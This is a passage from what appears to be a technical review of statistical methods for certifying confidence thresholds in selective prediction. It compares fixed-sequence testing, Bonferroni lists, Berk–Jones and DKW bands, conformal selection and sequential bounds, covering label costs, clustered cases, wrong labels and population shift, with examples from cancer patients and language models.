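For a single score, this discards little. In the running example, it would discard only the 10% point, because the 20% point has the same empirical risk and twice the coverage. It discards more in their own application, a language model that can skip some of its computation. Three thresholds control how much of the input, how many layers and how many attention components the model uses, which gives 6,480 combinations. At δ = 0.10, Bonferroni would test each combination at a level of about 0.000015.

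Pareto Testing was tested on five text-classification tasks, with the aim of minimising computation while limiting the loss of accuracy relative to the full model. It used the least computation of the valid methods at every limit tried. Ordering all 6,480 combinations by p-value, without first discarding the inferior ones, led to more computation because many combinations had similar accuracy but needed different amounts of computation. In the experiment where violations were counted, choosing from uncorrected p-values broke the limit more often than the permitted 10%.

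Later variants build the list of candidates differently. In the 2023 paper, Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues search only for settings whose estimated risk is close to the highest value that can pass. This saves effort when each setting requires training a new model. In their experiments, it also helped to exclude settings that were too cautious, not just those likely to fail. Farzaneh and Simeone warn that the candidates can be poorly ordered when the choosing part of the data is small, and describe a variant that adds prior knowledge, such as an expectation that more detailed prompts are more reliable.

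### Second attempts and repeated use

A second attempt is valid if the user has planned for it. Suppose a colleague holds the certifying part and answers only "pass" or "fail". The user allows for r attempts, tests each at level δ/r, and stops at the first pass. They do not have to name the later thresholds in advance. A third attempt, for instance, happens only after two fails, so the certifying labels cannot influence which threshold the user tries next. Given the choosing part, there are only r possible thresholds, so by the union bound the probability of a false pass is at most δ.

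With two attempts at 0.05 each, the user in the running example could try 60% coverage, find that it fails, and then certify 50%, where the p-value is 0.031. The 50% point would also pass with three attempts, but it would fail with four because the level for each attempt would be 0.025.

Dwork, Feldman et al. (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove that if the earlier answers could have taken N different forms, the next step is at most N times as likely to go wrong as it would be if fixed in advance. The correction therefore depends on how much the colleague reveals. If they report the number of errors, a failed attempt with 300 kept cases could have any count from 10 to 300. Each of these 291 counts could lead the user to a different second threshold, so the rule would require dividing the second attempt's share of δ by 291.

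Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout to let analysts run many queries on the same holdout set, with each query depending on earlier answers. The analyst sees only the algorithm's answers, not the holdout set itself. For each query, such as the joint error rate at some threshold, the algorithm compares the average on the choosing part with the average on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the average from the choosing part, which the analyst already had. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised tolerance, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and uses one unit of a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The noise makes the answers differentially private, which prevents the analyst from fitting their choices to the holdout set.

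Thresholdout can handle an enormous number of questions, but its proven guarantee requires far more data than most users have. For ten questions, an accuracy of two percentage points, a failure probability of 0.10 and the smallest possible budget, the constants in the theorem require about 23 million holdout cases. For ten questions fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound require about 6,600. Going from ten questions to a million only triples the number of cases Thresholdout needs, so the method suits very large data sets with very many questions. Even then, an error of two points in the joint error rate becomes 3.3 points in selective risk at 60% coverage.

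*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives explicit confidence bounds for Thresholdout's answers. Their width is at least the tolerance divided by the square root of the failure probability. With a tolerance of one point and a failure probability of 0.10, the width is at least 3.2 points, however large the holdout set is. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a similar gatekeeper that handles a wider class of hypotheses. A hospital that wants to certify a handful of thresholds will do much better with a few planned attempts or a fresh set of labels.

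### Swapping the two parts

To use both parts for both choosing and certifying, the user can choose a threshold on part A and test it on part B, then choose another on B and test it on A. If each test uses level δ/2, the union bound limits the chance of any false certificate to δ, even though the two tests share data. The user can then adopt either certified threshold.

Choosing a threshold on each part and certifying it on the other can raise the chance that at least one test passes, even when the error level is split between the two tests. Suppose both parts would lead the user to the threshold at 50% coverage in the running example. A single test at level 0.10 passes 75% of the time, while at least one of two tests at level 0.05 passes about 84% of the time. At 60% coverage, the chance rises from 39% to 47%.

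However, the choice made on B must not depend on anything learned from A. Someone who has studied the errors in A cannot forget them before turning to B, so swapping the parts works only with a written rule that a computer can apply to each part separately, or with two people who do not confer. Swapping gives up the informal judgement that made splitting attractive. Any score fitted to the labels must also be fitted separately in each direction.

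Adding the errors from the two tests and computing one binomial bound at level δ is not valid in general. If both directions select the threshold at 60% coverage, the combined count is 21 errors in 600 cases, the same as in the full calibration set. The bound would then be 4.67%, the same as the uncorrected pointwise bound, even though all 1,000 labels influenced the choice of threshold.

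## What simultaneous validity costs in coverage and labels

A guarantee that allows a late choice requires either that the system keep fewer cases, which leaves more for people to review, or that the user collect more labels. The running example, with 1,000 labelled cases, a 5% target and δ = 0.10, shows both effects.

### The methods on one data set

The labels column gives the number of labelled cases at which the threshold at 60% coverage would just pass, if coverage and error rates stayed the same. A fresh calibration set of that size would pass only about half the time.

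| Method | Coverage certified at 5% | Labels to certify 60% | What the user may choose late | Guarantee holds |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Exact bound at one threshold | 60%, if fixed in advance | 670 | nothing | at any sample size |
| Fixed-sequence testing | 60% | 670 | threshold | at any sample size |
| List of ten, Bonferroni | 50% | 1,900 | listed threshold, target | at any sample size |
| List of ten, multiplier bootstrap | 50% | 1,100 | listed threshold, target | approximately, in large samples |
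| SGR | between 50% and 62.5% | 1,900 | threshold | proof incomplete |
| Even split, one threshold | 50% | 1,300 | model, score, threshold, target | at any sample size |
| Berk–Jones band | none (lowest bound 5.7%) | 4,000 | any threshold, target | at any sample size, if simulated exactly |
| Exact bound at every rank | none (lowest bound 6.1%) | 5,600 | any threshold, target | at any sample size |
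| DKW ratio band | none (lowest bound 10.5%) | 20,400 | any threshold, target | at any sample size |
| Conformal selection | 73% of a new batch | – | size of the selection | on average |
| E-variables | 70% of a new batch, declared level 4.6% | – | size and declared level | for the average ratio |

The figure of 670 for fixed-sequence testing is based on starting the sequence at about 20% coverage, because starting at 10% would leave only 67 cases for a test that allows no errors.

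The Berk–Jones band needs about six times as many labels as fixed-sequence testing, but it lets the user change the target and report the bound itself. The list of ten thresholds allows the same at those thresholds with fewer than half as many labels as the band. A user who can name a few plausible thresholds in advance can therefore avoid much of the labeling the band requires.

### Extra cases for people to review

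The next table shows how many of every 1,000 incoming cases each method would send to a person. Each method can choose only from the ten coverages in the running example. The "no margin" column uses the naive rule, which has no guarantee. The DKW column uses the tighter version of the band, based on correct kept cases.

| Target risk | No margin | Fixed-sequence testing | List of ten, Bonferroni | Berk–Jones band | DKW band |
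|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | 400 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 300 | 400 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6% | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 7% | 200 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 8% | 100 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 300 |

At a 7% target, the list requires 100 more reviews per 1,000 cases than fixed-sequence testing, and the Berk–Jones band requires another 100. The number of extra reviews jumps at stricter targets, because once the target falls below the lowest point of a band, the user cannot certify anything and people must review every case. This happens between 5% and 4% for the list, and between 6% and 5% for the Berk–Jones band.

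More labels can recover the lost coverage. At the 5% target, a user of the list needs about 900 more labels to move from 50% to 60% coverage, which saves 100 reviews per 1,000 cases. If labelling a case takes as much work as reviewing one, the saved reviews offset the extra labelling after about 9,000 incoming cases. For the Berk–Jones band, 3,000 more labels save 600 reviews per 1,000 cases, which offsets the labelling after 5,000 cases. For the DKW ratio band, this takes about 32,000 cases.

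When the bounds certify no threshold, the user can also collect labels while the system runs. People decide every case, so the user only has to record what the system would have answered. The user should decide in advance how many cases to collect before recomputing the bounds, since stopping when the curve looks good is another choice made after seeing the data. Once the system starts answering cases itself, reviewers see only the low-confidence ones, so the user no longer gets labels for the high-confidence cases, which are the ones the user needs labeled.

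### Three ways of calibrating on cancer patients

Sesia and Svetnik measured these effects on the records of 7,000 people with advanced lung cancer. Selecting a patient as low-risk corresponds to keeping a case, and a selected patient having an event within the given time corresponds to an error. They aimed for an event rate of at most 10% among the selected patients, with δ = 0.10.

The simulated version kept the real patient characteristics but drew new event times from a random-forest model, so every outcome was known. Each of the 100 repetitions used 5,000 patients to train the survival model, 1,000 to calibrate the threshold and 1,000 as new patients. The pointwise method searched 200 thresholds for the most permissive one with a passing bound. The uniform method used a multiplier-bootstrap band over the same thresholds. The Learn then Test method ran two fixed sequences at δ/2 each,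 starting where the model predicted survival probabilities of 90% and 95%.

The last column comes from a separate experiment on the real event times, with a gradient-boosting survival model and the same sample sizes.

| Horizon | Method | Selected per 1,000, simulated | Runs selecting anyone | Estimated chance of exceeding 10% | Selected per 1,000, real data |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 months | Pointwise | 704 | 100% | 14% | 788 |
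| 2 months | Uniform | 548 | 90% | 4% | 705 |
| 2 months | Learn then Test | 601 | 90% | 5% | 740 |
| 2 months | Conformal selection | 760 | 100% | 29% | 874 |
| 3 months | Pointwise | 303 | 89% | 19% | 446 |
| 3 months | Uniform | 72 | 42% | 0% | 195 |
| 3 months | Learn then Test | 126 | 46% | 6% | 346 |
| 3 months | Conformal selection | 348 | 81% | 55% | 570 |

The pointwise search failed to meet its guarantee at both horizons, though by much less than would be expected from 200 independent tests. Conformal selection went above 10% even more often, but its guarantee applies only to the average.

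The uniform band selected about a fifth fewer patients than the pointwise search at two months, and about three quarters fewer at three months. The longer horizon was harder for every method, since even someone who knew every patient's true risk could have selected only 538 patients at three months, compared with 840 at two. When the risk curve runs close to the target, a slightly wider margin can rule out most of the useful thresholds.

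How much coverage the uniform band loses also depends on the quality of the ranking. On the real data at three months, when the gradient-boosting model ranked the patients, the uniform band selected 44% as many as the pointwise search. With a Cox model, the standard regression for survival times, it selected 84% as many.

Sesia and Svetnik estimated the chances of exceeding 10% by fitting a beta distribution to the true event rates behind the observed counts, because the event rate among the selected patients in each run is noisy. A run that selects nobody has no event rate and adds nothing to this fit. The estimates are therefore closer to failure rates among the runs that selected someone, whereas δ limits the failure rate over all runs.

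This changes how to read the paper's smallest experiment, which had only 100 calibration patients. Among runs that selected anyone, the estimated chance of exceeding 10% at two months was 16% for the uniform band and 12% for Learn then Test, apparently above the limit. But the methods selected anyone in only 53% and 29% of runs, so their failure rates over all runs were about 8% and 3%. At three months, the same calculation gives about 12% and 4%. With 100 runs and a large-sample method, the uniform band's 12% is weak evidence that the guarantee fails, but it doesn't show that the guarantee holds either.

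Learn then Test also lost its advantage with 100 calibration patients. At two months it selected 182 patients on average, compared with 267 for the uniform band, because noisy bounds often ended the walk early. In Balaji's experiments, with similarly small calibration sets, fixed-sequence testing did better than the Bonferroni list. The starting point probably explains much of the difference, since Balaji based it on the certification floor and the cancer study based it on the survival model's predictions.

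Accepting a higher failure probability, δ, also allows more patients to be selected. At three months in the simulation, raising δ from 0.10 to 0.20 increased the average number selected from 72 to 123 for the uniform band and from 126 to 177 for Learn then Test.

### What average coverage hides

The uniform band selected an average of 72 patients per 1,000, but it selected nobody in 58% of the runs and about 170 patients per run in the rest. A hospital calibrates once, so it needs to know how likely it is to get a certificate and how far it can trust one.

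The guarantee limits the chance that an issued certificate is false only to δ/P, where P is the chance of issuing a certificate. In the extreme case, a single threshold is fixed in advance and its true risk is just above the target. With δ = 0.1, the test then passes on about 10% of calibration sets, and every certificate it issues is false. The guarantee still holds because the procedure issues no certificate on the other 90%.

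Balaji simulated this problem with normally distributed scores, so that the true risk at every threshold was known, and drew 20,000 calibration sets in each of eight settings. The Bonferroni list chose an unsafe threshold in at most 0.3% of draws in every setting, far below the permitted 10%. The reliability of the certificates it did issue varied enormously. It depended largely on the score's AUC, which here means the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. (This is the area under the ROC curve, not under the risk-coverage curve.)

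With an AUC of 0.82, 154 calibration cases and a target of three quarters of the overall error rate, the list produced a certificate in 56% of draws, and 0.3% of those certificates were wrong. With an AUC of 0.71 and a target of half the overall error rate, it produced one in 0.5% of draws, and 52% of those were wrong. In the earlier setting with 78 calibration cases, 69% of certificates were wrong.

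These certificates are unreliable because a calibration set can pass such a strict test only if it happens to contain exceptionally few errors, which can occur whether or not the threshold is safe. In the settings with enough failures to measure, 90% of false certificates had a true risk of at most 1.13 to 1.28 times the target, depending on the setting.

A less cautious procedure can issue more trustworthy certificates. In the setting with an AUC of 0.71 and the stricter target, FS-floor, Balaji's version of fixed-sequence testing, chose an unsafe threshold in 2.2% of draws, several times as often as the list. But it issued certificates in 12% of draws, so only about 18% of its certificates were wrong, compared with 52% for the list. Using the full δ brings the failure rate closer to the permitted limit but produces many more true certificates.

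Balaji recommends reporting the chance of issuing a certificate next to the average coverage, and treating the guarantee as uninformative about issued certificates when that chance is at most δ. The simulation that sets FS-floor's starting point also estimates this chance before the user labels any calibration data. In Balaji's data, the chance averaged 28%, and the estimates were off by an average of 10 percentage points. They ranked the 21 combinations of model and score fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70.

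### Label budgets and score quality

The number of labels a user needs depends strongly on how well the score separates errors from correct answers. Balaji plotted this relationship for a simulated system with an overall error rate of 16%, a 12% target and δ = 0.10, using FS-floor started at twice the certification floor.

With an AUC of 0.76, the procedure needed about 200 labelled problems to issue a certificate in most draws, and about 500 for its average coverage to reach one half. With an AUC of 0.66, average coverage was still below one half at 3,000 problems.

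The true curves differ much less than these label budgets do. In the same normal model, someone who knew the true risk at every threshold could keep about 88% of answers using a score with an AUC of 0.76, and about 72% using one with an AUC of 0.66. The weaker score needs so many more labels mainly because its curve stays close to the target, and small differences in risk take large samples to detect.

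Part of the shortfall also comes from where the walk begins. With 3,000 problems, its first threshold keeps about 60 cases. With the weaker score, the true risk there is about 4%, yet the test fails about a fifth of the time and the walk stops without certifying any threshold. Starting later would waste fewer labels. FS-floor outperforms the Bonferroni list mainly when there are fewer than a few hundred problems, where dividing δ hurts most.

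When the score is poor, improving it may help the user more than labelling more calibration cases. The labels used to improve the score must be separate from the calibration set, so under a fixed labelling budget, using more for one leaves fewer for the other.

### The price of a longer menu

Cieślak and Czyżewski ask how many more labels an auditor needs to refute a vendor's false claim when the vendor has a larger menu of rules to choose from. The vendor claims that some rule on a fixed menu keeps at least a share κ of cases with a selective risk of at most α. To refute this, the auditor must show that every rule on the menu fails to meet the claim.

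Their intersection–union test works as follows:

1. For each rule, compute an exact upper bound on its coverage and an exact lower bound on its selective risk, each with failure probability δ/2.
2. Rule it out if the coverage bound is below κ or the risk bound is above α.
3. Reject the vendor's claim if this rules out every rule.

The test needs no correction for the number of rules on the menu. If the claim is true, some particular rule satisfies it, and the auditor can reject the claim only if one of the two bounds for that rule is wrong. This happens with probability at most δ, however many other rules the auditor examines.

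Adding rules to the menu leaves the error guarantee intact but reduces the auditor's power, because a bad rule can look good by chance and stop the auditor from rejecting a false claim.

Suppose each rule keeps the cases whose scores fall in at most K separate intervals, and every rule with enough coverage has a risk at least γ above the target. For many intervals and a small gap, the number of labels needed is

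N ≈ K(1 − κ)/(κγ²),

up to logarithmic factors and constants. No valid audit can do substantially better against all such false claims, even if it knows the distribution of scores, and the intersection–union test comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit.

The factor (1 − κ)/κ is the ratio of deferred to kept cases at the lowest permitted coverage. It is 1 when κ is 50% and 1/9 when κ is 90%. At 90%, the rules can differ only in which few cases they defer.

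An ordinary threshold keeps a single interval of scores, so it corresponds to K = 1. The matching lower limit applies only to large K, but the upper limit applies to any menu. For thresholds, the upper limit's main term is proportional to (1 − κ + γ) ln n / (κγ²). Even a menu with one rule needs on the order of α(1 − α)/γ² labels, so at high coverage, choosing freely among thresholds increases this number by little more than a logarithmic factor.

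In a simulation with a 10% target and a true risk of 14% for every rule, Cieślak and Czyżewski counted the labels needed to refute the claim 80% of the time. Their results imply that allowing four intervals instead of one requires about 2,500 to 3,000 extra labels when κ is 50%, and about 530 to 650 when κ is 90%. The number of extra labels fell by a factor of 7.7 as κ rose from 50% to 95%. The formula without its logarithms predicts a factor of 19, so the logarithmic terms matter at practical sample sizes.

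In their DKW comparator, the errors at the 2K endpoints of a rule's intervals can add up, so the margin on coverage and on the joint error rate is

2K√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the DKW margin is about 4 percentage points for K = 1, which is usable, but 17 points for K = 4, which is larger than most of the joint error rates involved. On outputs from an ImageNet classifier with κ = 90%, the DKW method gave a lower bound of 12.5% on the risk of every single-interval rule, and the exact intersection–union test gave 17.8%. With four intervals, the DKW bound fell to zero, while the exact test's bound was 17.7%.

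They also tested claims set five percentage points below the lowest risk that any four-interval rule could reach on these outputs. The intersection–union test refuted these claims in 80% of audits with 1,000 labels. A Bonferroni version refuted them in 28% of audits with 5,000 labels and in all audits with 10,000. The DKW version refuted none with 20,000.

In principle, some audits could keep the number of labels they need from growing linearly with K by pooling evidence from the whole score range instead of examining the best-looking rule. If errors are unrelated to the score and the risk gap is small enough, the number of labels can grow with √K instead. But a useful confidence score is related to errors by design, so it does not meet the first condition. On every classifier tested, a check for this relationship found it in all 200 audits of 500 cases.

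An auditor does not certify anything by refuting a claim or by failing to refute it. Splitting the data does not help the auditor, because if the auditor refutes one chosen rule, the vendor can name another.

### Matching the method to the choice

Fixed-sequence testing is normally the right method for a user who has fixed the score and the target and wants only to choose the threshold. With a few hundred labels or more, it gives nearly the same coverage as a threshold fixed in advance. With fewer labels, the choice of starting point matters most.

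If the target may also change, a short list of thresholds with exact bounds works best at 1,000 or 2,000 labels. A band over every threshold becomes practical at several thousand labels, where exact bounds at every rank are easy to compute and Berk–Jones is slightly tighter. The DKW band is simple and suits very large data sets. With 100,000 labels in the proportions of the running example, the DKW ratio band would give 4.2% at 60% coverage, only slightly looser than the 3.6% from a single exact bound.

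Comparing models or scores calls for splitting the data into one part for choosing and another for certifying, unless there are only a few combinations. Three scores with ten thresholds each make 30 combinations, and certifying a 5% risk with a Bonferroni correction then takes 112 kept cases with no errors. With an even split, it takes about 90 such cases in the full data set, and the user can try any number of scores on the choosing part.

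Conformal selection keeps the most cases when the user has a single batch and can accept an average guarantee, but it is a poor basis for a threshold that one hospital will use for years.

Whatever the method, a user who expects less than about a one-in-ten chance of certifying anything should change the plan before labelling, by relaxing the target, improving the score or paying for a larger calibration set.

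## When a valid band stops applying

The guarantees so far assume that the calibration cases are independent, correctly labelled draws from the population the system will be used on. They also assume that the user fixed the score beforehand and computed the band once. If one of these assumptions fails, the formulas still produce a band that looks the same as a valid one.

### Several cases from one source

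Suppose the 600 cases kept at 60% coverage in the running example come from 200 patients, three from each. If the system misunderstands something in a patient's history, it will probably err on all three records, so the second and third add little information. Survey statisticians measure this loss with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) cites for language-model evaluations:

design effect = 1 + ρ(c − 1),

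where c is the number of cases per patient and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same patient. With c = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the 600 cases are worth about 300 independent ones, with 10 or 11 errors. The pointwise bound rises from 4.67% to between 5.1% and 5.5%, and the threshold no longer passes. In a normal approximation, a user who ignored the clustering would certify a threshold with a true risk of exactly 5% about 18% of the time, instead of 10%.

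Accounting for clustering can increase the standard error a lot or hardly at all. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports both cases. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the unclustered one, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large.

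The simplest remedy is to draw one case at random from each patient or problem, as Balaji does, so that the exact binomial bound applies again. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) calls this single subsampling. For users who need a guarantee, it recommends a version that repeats the draw.

Counting each problem once may leave too few cases to certify a rule. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) certifies rules for deciding which answers to serve. Its 2,331 answers come from five related models attempting the same 500 problems, but its binomial test treats the answers as independent. With 23 rules, a 1.5% target and δ = 0.05, a rule must keep at least 406 answers to be certified, even if none of them is wrong. If half of the problems are used for calibration and each counts once, there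 are only 250 cases. The error rate on held-out answers stayed below 1.5% in all 15 splits, so the rules may well be good, but 250 independent cases are too few to certify them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the dependence and report wider bounds that count each served problem once.

To use all the cases, the user can resample whole clusters. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) has 2,000 test decisions from 400 documents, and its bootstrap resamples documents, keeping each one's five decisions together. For a multiplier-bootstrap band, the user would add up each patient's influence terms and multiply the sum by a single random weight.

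Resampling also has limits. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters. Resampling also requires the user to know which cases belong together. The data set in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) has no patient identifiers, so nobody can group the alarms by patient or check that they are independent.

Counting patients instead of cases can also change which risk is bounded. Suppose 90 patients have one kept case each, with a 2% error rate, and ten patients have ten each, with an 8% error rate. If we draw one random case per patient, the average risk is 2.6%, but the risk over all kept cases is 5.2%. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) makes this kind of change deliberately. It pools five models' answers to medical questions and bounds the average error rate per question instead of the error rate over all answers.

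### A score refitted to the calibration labels

Refitting the score to the calibration labels is a search over scores, which a band for one score does not cover.

The effect can be large. Balaji's probe is a linear model that predicts whether an answer is correct from thousands of internal measurements of the language model. It separated its own training answers almost perfectly, but its AUC on new answers averaged only about 0.75. A score this flexible, fitted to the 1,000 calibration cases in the running example, could rank all 890 correct cases ahead of the errors. Even exact bounds at every rank would then put the risk at 89% coverage at 1.0% or less. The true risk would be 11% if nothing the score had learned carried over to new cases.

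A band also stops applying after less obvious changes, such as rewriting a prompt after reading the calibration errors. A curve that gets clearly worse on fresh cases is a sign of this problem. Wang's bound still holds when you choose from a finite list of scores and thresholds fixed in advance, but a newly fitted score requires fresh cases.

### Adding labels and looking again

A user whose threshold narrowly fails might label another 200 cases and recompute the band, repeating this until a threshold passes. The guarantee must then hold every time the band is computed, as well as at every threshold.

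*Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) studies this problem for a clinical risk model that is refitted as patients arrive. The model predicts the risk of a rare outcome for each patient profile, and doctors refer patients whose risk is above a threshold, such as 10%. At each planned look, the method computes an interval for each profile's risk and certifies the decision if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. With K looks and M profiles, the union bound gives each interval a half-width equal to the 1 − δ/(2KM) quantile of the standard normal distribution times the standard error.

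In one simulation, 40 profiles had risks exactly at the threshold, so any interval that excluded the threshold was wrong. For δ = 0.05, the table gives the share of 1,000 runs with at least one wrong interval.

| Planned looks | Ordinary 95% intervals | Corrected intervals | Corrected half-width, in standard errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 18.9% | 0.4% | 3.23 |
| 4 | 53.9% | 0.4% | 3.61 |
| 8 | 65.1% | 0.5% | 3.78 |
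| 20 | 76.2% | 0.4% | 4.00 |

Going from one look at the data to twenty widens the corrected intervals by only 24%. The intervals are very conservative because the looks and the profiles are strongly correlated. The guarantee requires large samples and a correct risk model. When Foo and Chang left a quadratic term out of the model, every run that stopped had certified at least one wrong decision.

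The same correction works for risk-coverage curves. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the running example are the data available at the last of several planned looks, each of which tests ten thresholds. With three looks, each bound has a level of 0.0033 and the user can still certify 50% coverage. With four looks they can certify only 30%, and with five they can certify nothing. Fixed-sequence testing loses much less coverage because it divides δ only by the number of looks. If the tests start at 20% coverage, the user can still certify 50% with twenty planned looks.

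A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that, with probability 1 − δ, hold at every sample size, so the user does not have to decide in advance when to check them. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) constructs a simple one by giving each sample size n a failure probability of 6δ/(π²n²), which adds up to δ over all n. The user can then check the bounds after every label, but the bounds are much wider. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.10, the margin in Hoeffding's inequality rises from 3.4 to 9.1 percentage points.

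Betting gives a tighter method. The account of it in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* compares the evidence to a gambler's wealth, and credits Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro with running such a bet for each candidate threshold. For selective risk, a simple version works as follows:

1. Fix the thresholds, their order and a guess q below the target α. Here α = 5% and q = 2.5%.
2. Start each threshold with a wealth of 1. Whenever a labelled case above that threshold arrives, multiply the wealth by (1 − q)/(1 − α) = 1.026 if the system was right, or by q/α = 0.5 if it was wrong.
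3. At any time, go through the thresholds in order and certify each one whose wealth is at least 1/δ = 10. Stop at the first that falls short.

If a threshold's true risk is at least α, its wealth does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The chance of ever issuing a false certificate is therefore also at most δ, by the same argument as for fixed-sequence testing.

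In the running example, the wealth is 43 at 20% coverage, 78 at 50% and 1.6 at 60%. A walk that starts at 20% therefore certifies 50% coverage, compared with 60% for a single look, but the user may look at the data as often as they like.

*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* covers only monotone losses, so it can limit the joint error rate but not selective risk. With a 3% limit and 1,000 cases, its formula allows 12 kept errors, while a single exact bound allows 22, and coverage falls from just over 60% to about 50%. The paper also proves that if a method of this form uses a margin that shrinks faster than √(ln ln n / n), the risk will exceed the target at infinitely many sample sizes.

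### Wrong labels

The band bounds the error rate recorded in the labels. If graders overlook three errors in ten, a system with a true selective risk of 7% appears to have a risk of 4.9%. With enough labels, any of the bands would certify it at a 5% target.

A user who knows that graders miss at most 30% of the errors among kept cases can divide the bound by 0.7. In the running example, the 4.67% pointwise bound at 60% coverage becomes 6.7%. The 30% figure has to come from a second, more careful grading because it can't be estimated from the calibration labels.

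Graders who mark correct answers as wrong make the band too cautious. If they do this to 1% of answers, the 45 most confident cases contain at least one false error 36% of the time. One false error is enough to end a fixed-sequence walk that starts at the certification floor.

Wang studies prediction sets calibrated on contaminated data. In one simulation, a fifth of the calibration cases came from a different distribution, and sets designed to contain the truth 90% of the time did so only 87.1% of the time. Discarding suspicious cases with a fixed cutoff raised this to 89.5%, because the contaminated cases looked unusual. In another simulation, the contaminated cases looked like clean ones, and the sets contained the truth only 87.5% of the time after discarding.

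If the analyst chooses the cutoff on the same calibration sample, the usual guarantee no longer holds, but Wang's uniform bound does. For K cutoffs fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − β, every cutoff satisfies

P(set contains the truth) ≥ r/N − d − √(ln(2K/β)/(2N)).

Here N is the number of remaining cases, r is the rank of the score that sets the limit, and d is the loss that results because the remaining cases differ from clean ones. The last term shrinks as N grows, but d does not.

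When Wang increased the calibration set from 320 to 10,000 cases, a conservative lower bound rose from 71% to 85%. A value calculated from the simulation's known distributions stayed at about 88.5%, below 90%. An exact binomial bound computed on a separate sample with clean labels avoids the problem.

*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tests systems that confirm from video that a surgeon has reached a safe view of the anatomy. It sets a separate limit on false confirmations in videos where experts disagreed about the correct label. Calibrating the systems for all videos together exceeded that limit in essentially every repetition.

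### A different population

Balaji also took the seven models' certified thresholds from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and applied them with the same scores to science, common-sense and logic questions. The target for each model was its overall error rate on GSM8K. The test covered 72 combinations of model, score and benchmark.

| New task's overall error rate | Combinations | Error rate among kept answers above target |
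|---|---:|---:|
| above the target | 45 | 40 |
| below the target | 27 | 0 |

The error rate among kept answers exceeded the target by as much as 28 percentage points. The median error rate among kept answers was 94% of the new task's overall error rate, so the scores had lost nearly all their ability to pick out errors. If the scores were completely uninformative, the error rate would exceed the target on exactly the harder tasks, which is close to what happened. Many of the 72 results share a model, so they are not independent, and all the models are small.

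Coverage was not a reliable warning sign. OLMo-3-7B, one of the seven models, had a 34% target. Using its confidence score, it kept 33% of answers on GSM8K and 44% on the logic questions, where 60% of the kept answers were wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar problem with satellite images degraded by effects such as cloud and blur. As the degradation got worse, the accuracy gained by deferring the least confident 10% fell to zero, and for some models became negative, without the change showing in the models' confidence.

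Thresholds do sometimes transfer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) calibrated thresholds on one benchmark of long factual answers and applied them to another, and the risks stayed broadly in line with the targets. Those two benchmarks were much more alike than school mathematics and logic puzzles are.

The band's width measures only sampling error, so a wider band does not solve this problem. With unlimited calibration labels, the band would shrink to the exact curve for GSM8K, which would still be the wrong curve for logic questions. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) makes a similar distinction for prediction sets. Dependence among calibration cases changes how the threshold varies from sample to sample, whereas a shift in the new cases changes the result that a given threshold produces. A wider margin can allow for the extra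 variation, but it can allow for a shift only if the user knows how large the shift could be.

Weighting can correct for a change in the mix of cases. Suppose the 600 kept cases include 100 from intensive care, with 8 errors, and 500 from ordinary wards, with 13 errors. A second hospital expects half of its kept cases to come from intensive care and half from ordinary wards. Giving each intensive-care case a weight of 3 and each ward case a weight of 0.6 raises the estimated risk from 3.5% to 5.3%. The standard error nearly doubles, from 0.75 to 1.4 percentage points, because the 100 intensive-care cases now carry half of the total weight.

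Weighting works only if the error rate within each group is the same at both hospitals and the user knows the new mix of groups. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* includes a weighted version for monotone losses, which also requires known weights. Weighting cannot correct for an unmeasured change, such as a new scanner that makes ward cases harder.

Otherwise the user needs labels from the new population. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* compared calibration on the old domain, on reweighted old data, on the new domain, and on both domains combined. Adding old data to the new labels did no better than using the same number of new labels alone. For one pair of question-answering data sets, every strategy failed safely by keeping nothing.

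A system can also change its own population of answers. Balaji calibrated thresholds on single answers, then had the models write 32 answers per problem and submit the one with the highest score. This selection favours wrong answers that happen to score well. For one model with the probe score, the error rate among kept answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. Recalibrating on answers selected the same way restored the guarantee, but average coverage fell to 0.5% or less in three of the four main combinations. In the fourth, selection had made the model more accurate, and coverage rose from 9% to 22%.

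To find out whether the risk has changed, the user can label a random sample of the cases that the system keeps during deployment. If the risk has doubled from 5% to 10%, a test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% detects the increase about 86% of the time with a sample of 200.
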